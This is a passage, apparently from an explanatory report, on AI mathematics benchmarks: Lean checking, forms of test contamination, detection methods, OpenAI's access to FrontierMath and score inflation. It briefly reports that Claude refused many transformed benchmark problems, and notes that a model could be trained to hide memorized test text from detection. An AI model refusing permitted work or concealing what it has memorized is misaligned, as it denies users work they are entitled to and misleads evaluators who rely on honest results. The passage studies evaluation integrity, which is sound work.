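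OpenAI said the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. That average covers only the successes. If each failed attempt used as much computing, the cost per published result would be almost 11 times as high, or about $1,000 to $11,000. Some results did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI acknowledged that one exception was a paper proving that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

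The evidence on whether people helped the AI is weaker. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That would leave little room for guidance during the work, but a prompt can contain a useful idea. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders could not check the claim for the rest.

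None of these disclosures shows how much the model took from the literature. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A combination of known methods can still be an important discovery, and specialists need time to judge how new it is.

Of the 372 problems, 156 (about 42%) came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the intended theorems. The statement about the zeta function leaves little room for error because it is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A theorem that depends on many new definitions needs much more checking.

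The results without Lean proofs depended on ordinary checking, and OpenAI warned in its notes that some of them might have faults (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

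Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that is a poor estimate of the true error rate, since nobody could have read all the papers in a day. Errors can also spread when results depend on one another. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. Lean would have caught a wrong sign at the step where it occurred, before other papers relied on it.

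### Lean still marks only pass or fail

When a problem is stated correctly, Lean largely removes the doubts about grading that Frieder and colleagues raised, but their complaint about right-or-wrong scoring still applies. Astra's 66 failed attempts in the official Erdős run all score zero, whether the model had no useful idea or had a correct argument that it could not finish writing in Lean.

Partial results score zero as well. OpenAI's model solved only special cases of about 100 of its 372 problems. Mathematicians may value many of those results, but none would earn credit under the rules of FrontierMath Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the rules also give no credit for showing that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, such as the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians might regard such a result as the last word on the subject for now, since it would explain why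 nobody can prove the Erdős conjecture.

Lean could help with partial credit by showing exactly which steps of an unfinished proof are missing. But the share of lemmas completed can be a misleading score. A proof with nine of its ten lemmas complete might get 90%, even if the nine are routine and the missing one is as hard as the original problem, or is the original problem in different words. Lean can confirm that the nine lemmas are correct, but a mathematician has to decide how much credit they deserve.

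## What contamination is and how it is detected

Contamination is the presence of test material in what a model has learned from or can look up. It can cast doubt on any high score, because the model may have already seen the answers instead of working them out. Lean can't resolve this doubt, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

### Forms of contamination

Contamination can happen in several ways, starting with the most direct:

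- The training data contain the exact problem with its solution.
- They contain a paraphrase or translation, so the wording differs but the method and answer are the same.
- They contain a near-variant with different numbers. The model can copy the method but has to redo the calculation.
- They contain an obscure paper that solves the problem, which the test's designers did not know about.
- The model finds a solution by searching the web during the test.
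- The model's developer has access to the problems or answers. It could train the model on them, or use them to choose between versions of the model.

Knowing theorems is not contamination, because a theorem can help with many problems, whereas a memorized solution helps with only one. Suppose a test asks for a proof that the product of any five consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 120. A model that knows the formula for counting choices can prove this in one line, because the product of *n*, *n* + 1, *n* + 2, *n* + 3 and *n* + 4 is 120 times the number of ways to choose 5 objects from *n* + 4, and that number is always whole.

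Practice on similar problems is legitimate for the same reason. Students prepare for the AIME by working through old papers, and what they learn helps them on the new one. Practice is harder to distinguish from contamination when the problems differ from the test only in their numbers. A good score then shows that the model can handle those patterns, but is weak evidence of broader ability.

A new theorem that follows from an old lemma is a harder case. Suppose a paper from 1975 contains a lemma that implies the theorem in two lines, but nobody has noticed. A model that recalls the lemma and sees the connection has done real mathematics. But if the tester chose the problem because it should take a specialist several weeks, the success does not show that the model can do several weeks' work. This is probably what happened on FrontierMath when GPT-5.4 Pro used a 2011 preprint. If the lemma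 were the theorem in different notation, the model would only have to translate it, and most people would call that contamination.

Testers also disagree about whether models should be allowed to search the web. Epoch AI has allowed it on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and mathematicians may look up papers too. FrontierMath Erdős gives models an offline collection of papers instead.

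### Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to have solved ten open problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

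Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he knew of no paper that solved the problem. The original post disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologized.

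Bloom also called GPT-5's ability to search the literature useful and impressive. But a benchmark that relied on the website's labels would have credited the model with ten discoveries that other people had already made.

The same mistake happened again at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős problem 333 that he and a friend had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that one had solved without human help. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind described running its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. The team reported new solutions to four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

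A model can rediscover a proof independently, so the existence of an older solution does not prove that the model copied it. Even if the two arguments are very similar, the problem might just have one natural solution.

Terence Tao therefore speaks of "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a spectrum, with the model reproducing a solution from its training data at one end. Towards the other end, it applies or combines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research. They warn that even a famous open problem may need only a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed. Poor citations make it harder to place a solution on this spectrum. In First Proof's October 2026 test, reviewers judged that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately.

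### Searching the training data

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the test problems. The usual method looks for matching n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. If *n* is 13, for example, a 50-word problem contains 38 n-grams, and a program marks the problem as contaminated if any of them appears in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

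This method is fast and simple, but it misses reworded problems. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18 a day. In Yang and colleagues' reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The numbers and the answer are the same, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row.

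Yang and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of the GSM8K test problems. Its score on the original problems rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. This is close to a worst case, because they deliberately trained the model on the whole test. A few copies in a huge training set would probably have a much smaller effect.

Word matching can also raise false alarms. Two different questions about group theory may have the same four answer options, such as "True, True" and "False, True", and so share a run of twelve words.

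Embeddings are one way to catch reworded test problems. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and flags training texts whose lists are close enough to a test problem's. But a strict threshold misses paraphrases, and a loose one flags unrelated questions on the same subject. Yang and colleagues got better results by using embeddings to find the closest training texts and then asking GPT-4 whether each restated the test problem.

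With this method they found that a training set generated by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. A developer can therefore contaminate a model without copying the test, by training it on text from another model that has seen the problems.

All these searches require the training data, which most leading AI companies keep secret, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies report. Even if a company honestly reports no matches, its search may have missed paraphrases.

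### Looking for signs of memory

Researchers who don't have the training data can test the model instead. Likelihood-based tests use the probability that a language model gives to each token of a text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. If each of a problem's last 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model would produce that ending about 12% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.3, it would do so about once in 29 billion attempts.

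A model tends to assign high probabilities to text that appeared often in its training data, but also to any predictable text, including the stock phrases of contest problems. The tester therefore needs to compare the problem's probability with that of other text, such as paraphrases of the problem or new problems in the same style.

Another likelihood test uses the order of the problems. A benchmark usually circulates as a file, and a model trained on that file may assign a higher probability to the published order than to others. The tester compares the published order with 99 random ones. If the published order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, that order has only a 1% chance of being ranked most likely. The test therefore has a known rate of false alarms, but it can miss problems that appeared in the training data separately or reworded. Both kinds of likelihood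 test need detailed probabilities from the model, which many companies do not release.

A completion test needs only the model's output. The tester shows the model the beginning of a problem and lets it continue. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and to five other benchmarks.

One MATH-500 problem is "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, only the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". The model reproduced the rest of the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7, which is the number of divisors of 24 apart from 1. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued with a different question. The number 2²⁴ cannot be worked out from the opening words, so mathematical skill cannot explain how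 Qwen completed the question.

The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (contest problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

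The Qwen models came out in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME and this version of LiveMathBench existed, and they completed none of the problems from either test. They also completed almost none of Minerva Math, which had been public since 2022, so models do not always memorize a public test.

After seeing the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama reproduced 17.8% of the endings, presumably because many short endings are easy to guess. One correct ending is therefore weak evidence of contamination. A completion test needs to compare models, because a large gap between them on many problems is much stronger evidence.

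A model can also remember a question without remembering its answer. Wu and colleagues tested for remembered answers by showing models only 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checking their final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama got 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, they got 2.0% and 1.0%.

These results support a doubt that Frieder and colleagues raised in 2024 about QwQ, a related model from the Qwen team. QwQ had matched a score of over 90% on MATH, but nobody had reported testing it for contamination. Wu and colleagues did not show how much of any Qwen model's score came from memory, because a model that remembers a problem may also be able to solve it.

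A model can pass a completion test and still be contaminated. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on reworded problems won't reproduce the original wording. A developer could also train a model not to recite familiar texts, which would hide what it has memorized without removing it.

### Can random rewards teach mathematics?

Contamination can also mislead researchers about how to train models. Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random. If random rewards worked in general, models could get better at mathematics without anyone checking their answers.

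Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did not help Llama. Qwen might have memorized the problems, or it might have been good enough at mathematics to benefit even from random rewards.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. One was 45² − (94/6)/((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², which is about 8,586.0004. Qwen improved steadily on problems with five or ten steps when trained with accurate rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

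Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers. The training algorithm discourages large changes in a token's probability, with limits at 20% above and below its starting value. Within those limits, the effects of random rewards cancel out on average. Outside them, the algorithm pushes the probability back. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up. Tokens that are already likely therefore become more likely, and on a memorized test those tokens make up the memorized answer.

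Qwen's apparent gain from random rewards was mostly a return to a score that the model could already reach with a different prompt format.

The experiment does not completely rule out the explanation based on ability, because long arithmetic differs from contest mathematics in other ways. Shao and colleagues thought random rewards encouraged Qwen to reason in computer code, which may help more on contest problems than on long decimals. New contest problems would have made a closer comparison. Still, the results show that improvement by one family of models on an old public test is poor evidence for a training method. Wu and colleagues recommend uncontaminated tests and several families of models.

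### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping a test private prevents most accidental leaks, but it doesn't stop the test's funders from seeing it. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI had even told them not to email each other about the problems, in case the problems leaked. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with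 contributors. It had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development at all. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still unfinished.

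*Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025) is a discussion in which Lean users disagreed about how serious this was. Jason Rute, an AI researcher, called the secrecy a huge mistake but thought the reaction was too harsh. He argued that people had trusted AI companies for years not to train on public tests such as MATH, so early access to FrontierMath was no reason to assume cheating. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard felt he had been tricked into publicly praising the benchmark's difficulty and called the affair a publicity stunt.

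Critics on LessWrong argued that a promise not to train on the problems would not prevent the main danger. A company could test many small or unfinished models on FrontierMath and keep whichever design scored best. The problems would never enter the training data, but the final model would still be tuned to the test. One contributor added that even a written promise would be hard to check, and that developers often don't notice when test problems get into their training data.

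The economist Paul Romer objected to the holdout set itself. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, but OpenAI would own the holdout problems and see their statements. Even without the solutions, a company could try to solve the problems or collect training material on the same topics.

For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private problem statements and the solutions to 237. Epoch AI later withheld more for Tier 4, keeping back both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems. The table compares OpenAI models on the two groups, using results from Epoch AI and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The figures for GPT-5 Pro count problems solved in at least one of two runs.

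| Model | Tier | Solved, OpenAI had solutions | Solved, solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If the models had memorized OpenAI's copies of the solutions, they should have done better on those problems. In Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. However, the held-out problems may have been easier or had fewer faulty answer keys, which could hide a benefit from access. Running another company's model on both groups would help settle this. If it had the same gap as OpenAI's models, access probably made little difference.

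In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 percentage points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the holdout problems. The standard error of this difference is about 7.5 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. A holdout set of 53 problems is large enough to reveal wholesale memorization but too small to detect a modest benefit from having the solutions.

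Errors in answer keys provide a more direct test of contamination. If a model gives the same wrong twelve-digit answer as the key, it has very probably been exposed to the key, unless a solver would naturally make the same error.

Access to the solutions cannot explain the latest scores on Tier 4. OpenAI still has access to only part of the benchmark, yet its GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 solved most of the problems.

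Holdout sets also become less secure with use. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, Epoch AI has to send it the problems, and the developer could in principle recover them from its records. Some companies offer services that they say keep no such records, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

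## How far contamination raises scores

A model may gain nothing from having seen a test problem, because it might have solved the problem anyway. To estimate the gain, researchers compare the model's score on problems that could be in its training data with its score on equally difficult problems that could not be. They treat the gap as inflation.

### Real and false gaps

Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the problems without help. It has also memorized the answers to a share *m* of the exposed ones, whether or not it could have solved them. It then scores *p* on the unexposed problems and *p* + (1 − *p*)*m* on the exposed ones, so the inflation is

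(1 − *p*)*m*

If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the problems, its score rises by 18 percentage points if it could solve 10% of them on its own, but by only 1 point if it could solve 95%. A strong model can therefore have seen much of a test with almost no effect on its score. Inflation is the greatest risk on new, difficult benchmarks, where scores without contamination are low.

The comparison is misleading if one set of problems is harder than the other, because a model that has memorized nothing could solve 90% of easy problems and only 60% of hard ones.

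| Test | Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 80 | 20 | 84% |
| New test, slightly harder | 60 | 40 | 78% |
| New test, slightly easier | 90 | 10 | 87% |

The harder new test makes the old score look inflated by 6 points, although nothing has leaked. The easier one would hide real inflation of 3 points.

### Comparisons with new problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitates GSM8K. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so the selling price must be $44. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. To keep the difficulty similar, the researchers matched the two sets by the number of steps in the solutions and by the size of the answers, since models make more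 mistakes with large numbers.

GSM1k closely matched GSM8K in three checks. Nineteen people asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both. GSM1k was therefore no harder than GSM8K, and possibly a little easier.

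The largest drop in score on GSM1k was 8%. Almost all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of them, so it had not simply memorized answers. The leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop.

Frieder and colleagues wrote later that year that published tests have "a short half-life", but the strongest models' scores on GSM8K were hardly inflated even though it had been public for more than two years. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations. These models might be good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers might have filtered the training data better. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score was not inflated. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so the researchers favoured the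 first explanation.

Contests are another source of new problems. MathArena tests models on each contest within hours or days of its release. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also used this approach in *MathArena* to look for inflated scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year by the 2025 contest.

They used human results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose a score of 60% in 2025 earned a contestant the same rank as 65% in 2024. A model that scored 60% in 2025 should then have scored about 65% in 2024, and a higher 2024 score suggests contamination.

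Many models scored 10–20% higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicted. QwQ-Preview-32B, the model whose MATH score Frieder and colleagues had doubted, scored about 40% higher than predicted. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a harder student contest run by Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues think HMMT is less likely to be in training data because it is less well known.

A gap of 10–20% for one model is weak evidence of contamination, because each AIME set has only 30 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of the difference between two years is about 13 percentage points. Finding such a gap in many models doesn't settle the matter either, because they were all tested on the same problems. If the 2024 problems happened to be easier for AI models relative to people, every model would look contaminated. But such a difference between the problem sets cannot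 explain why QwQ's gap was so much larger than the other models' gaps.

New contests can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found problems online that were similar to 8 of the 30 on the 2025 AIME and to one HMMT problem. Most of these contest problems were easy and hardly affected the results.

By May 2026 the best models scored too high for these contests to show much inflation. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 HMMT, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. OpenAI released the model in April, two months after the contests, so its training data could have included the problems. Even so, a model that scores 97% on one year's contest can gain at most 3 points from a leak of another year's problems, if the two contests are equally difficult.

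### Comparisons with altered problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions. The drop from the original problems to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

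Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the gap, but luck may account for part of it. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the 50 new sets differed by more than 12 points, although each problem required the same steps in every set. The original 100 problems are only one such set, so a model could do unusually well on them by chance.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Their statistical method accounted for versions of the same problem being similarly difficult. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

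They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so a problem with 16 and 3 gets about 1.7, and one with 160 and 30 gets about 3.7. After they controlled for this measure, half of the 8 significant changes were no longer significant. In those cases, the altered problems may simply have required harder arithmetic.

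In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated changes that preserve a problem's difficulty from changes that increase it. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two new versions of each: a simple one that needs the same method as the original, and a hard one that looks similar but that the original method no longer solves.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
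|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple versions show little or no inflation for the three strongest models and perhaps 5 or 6 points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

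MetaMath-13B has the clearest signs of memorization. Huang and colleagues drew problems from MATH's training section, which developers may freely use, and from its test section. On the training problems, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple versions, but on the test problems it rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the changes had made the problems harder, its score should have fallen on the test problems too.

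The hard versions are harder by design, so the drop in scores on them does not measure inflation. They do show a different effect of memory. In one original problem, the task is to find the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. This changes the answer to 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12.

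Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed about 40% and 25% of them, respectively, to memorization. These memorization errors show that a model can misapply a familiar method, but not that its score on the original problems was too high.

In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) altered 100 problems from the Putnam, the mathematics contest for undergraduates. They reworded the problems and renamed the variables, and also changed constants in 37 of them. One problem is to count the points on a grid running from 0 to 2011 in each direction that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The solution gives 5*N* − 2 for a grid from 0 to *N*, so replacing 2011 with 4680 changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398 without making the problem harder.

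| Model | Original problems | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B (base) | 9% | 9% |

The paper's abstract reports that o1-preview's score dropped by 19.6 percentage points, but its table shows a drop of 8 points. Even so, the changes to the problems are so harmless that inflated scores are a more plausible explanation for the drops than they were for GSM-Symbolic. The drops may understate the inflation, because 63 of the variations have the same answer as the original, and a model that recognizes the problem could still recall that answer.

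*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different gap, between a model's average score on three versions of each problem and the share of problems it gets right in all three. The 5,062 undergraduate problems come from the homework system at the researchers' university, which varies the numbers to stop students from copying. The best model, o1-mini, solved all three versions of 56.3% of the problems, about 12 points below its average score.

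Ordinary mistakes can produce such a gap without any contamination. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version would solve all three only 73% of the time, which is 17 points lower. Comparing scores on the published versions with scores on fresh ones would be a better test of contamination. Xu and colleagues plan to release fresh versions once the leading open models reach saturation.

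Studies from 2026 also found drops, but the causes of these drops are uncertain. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems under six increasingly strict settings. Under the mildest setting, Grok 3's score fell by 1.1%, GPT-4.1's by 2.8% and Llama 3.1 405B's by 4.8%. Under the strictest, all three scores fell by 12–14%. A memorized answer should stop helping once the problem has changed enough to have a different answer, so a drop that keeps growing after that probably comes at least partly from harder problems.

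*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on transformed problems that they had to decode before solving. All five open models lost accuracy. The three closed models mostly kept theirs, though Claude refused many of the transformed problems. A refusal or a decoding error lowers the score but doesn't show whether the model had memorized the original problem.

### Contaminating a model on purpose

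Researchers who train their own models can control exactly what the training data contains. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven benchmarks, mostly about common sense and general knowledge, and divided them into comparable groups. They kept one group out of the training data and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. The table shows the scores for models of four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

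| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Score gains from contamination faded when training continued on fresh text. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of benchmark questions to the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its scores rose by 17 points on average. Fresh text for 13% of the remaining training then cut that gain by 87%, to about 2 points. With enough fresh text, a smaller model with 124 million parameters lost even the benefit of 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on newer OLMo models and also found significant forgetting.

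It may take more copies of a mathematics test in the training data to raise scores, because the model has to write a solution instead of choosing between given answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Ten copies had almost no effect on the scores, but about 100 copies raised them sharply. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, four copies raised the score of a similar-sized model by 11 points.

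Long solutions are harder to reproduce from memory because one wrong token can make the model depart from the memorized text. A model that reproduces each token correctly with probability 99% will reproduce 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, and 400 tokens 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that choosing tokens more randomly cut heavily contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40.

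When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than models that had never seen the test. But these small models could solve almost no MATH problems on their own, so they could benefit only from word-for-word recall. A more capable model might also learn something useful from the leaked solutions.

Comparing a model's scores on original and altered problems can understate how much contamination inflates the original score. Gulati and colleagues trained a model on the original Putnam problems. Its score on 100 originals rose from 23% to 80%, and its score on the altered versions rose from 12% to 33%. The gap between the two scores after training was 47 points, less than the 57 points that training had added to the score on the originals.

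These experiments suggest that a few stray copies of a test early in a long training run probably do little harm. Deliberate or repeated training on the test near the end of the run can make its score meaningless, because little new text follows to dilute the effect.

### Countermeasures

A hidden set of problems is most useful if it closely matches the published set. Test designers could write all the problems, pair them by field, difficulty and technique, and publish one from each pair at random. Neither set would be systematically harder, so a model that scored clearly higher on the published problems would probably have benefited from exposure to them.

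Reliably detecting a difference between scores on two sets of problems takes many problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of the difference between two sets of *n* problems is √(0.5/*n*). A gap of 5 percentage points is two standard errors only if each set has 800 problems, although closely matching each problem in one set to a problem in the other would reduce that number. Writers can produce 800 school problems, but each research problem may take weeks, and FrontierMath's holdout set has only 53 problems for its first three tiers.

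Sending hidden problems to a company's servers can expose them, as with FrontierMath. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but they held back a small number of GSM1k problems in case this was wrong. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on those they had kept, a leak would be likely. But with so few problems held back, they would not detect a modest effect. Testers can avoid the risk with open models by running them on their own computers, but with closed models they may have to retire hidden problems after a few uses.

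When a test is kept private, outsiders cannot check the results. Balunovic and colleagues also object that the test's owners can give access to some companies and not others. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it.

Publishing new problems every year avoids most of this secrecy, but few contests are still hard enough for the best models. MathArena now also draws questions from the abstracts of new research papers and updates the set regularly. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on these questions. Models cannot use web search during the test, which stops them from finding the papers but makes the test less like real research.

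Generated variants are easy to produce in almost unlimited numbers. But they reuse the original reasoning, as Balunovic and colleagues point out, so a model that has memorized a method can still apply it. Variants are most informative when checks with people or older models have confirmed that they are as difficult as the originals.

Testers can also remove every problem whose solution appeared before a model's knowledge cutoff, as Epoch AI can do with its unsolved Erdős problems. This requires an accurate cutoff date for every stage of training. Removing these problems also makes the test harder, because people and AI systems tend to solve the easiest problems first. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a test's 20 easier problems and 5% of its 80 harder ones, for an overall score of 10%. Removing the 20 easier problems lowers the model's score to 5%, even if none of their solutions were in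 its training data.

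## Expert-graded research problems and the work that tests leave out

Another way to avoid contamination is to use problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The testers know that a solution exists, but a model can't have learned it from the internet. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, collects such problems from its contributors' own work. It released three batches of ten in 2026.

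### The first batch

In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems with encrypted solutions, each at most five pages long. Anyone had a week to try them with any AI system. AI systems collectively solved at least six, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

This round had no funding and no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the results. Some solutions were almost impossible to check, and the organisers could not always tell how much a person had guided the AI. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported AI solutions to two of the problems. Both solutions were still under audit after the week ended.

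A collective total also shows little about any one system. If 20 teams each had an independent 5% chance of solving each problem, the chance that at least one team would solve a given problem would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Together they would solve about six of the ten problems, although a typical team would solve none or one.

### The second batch

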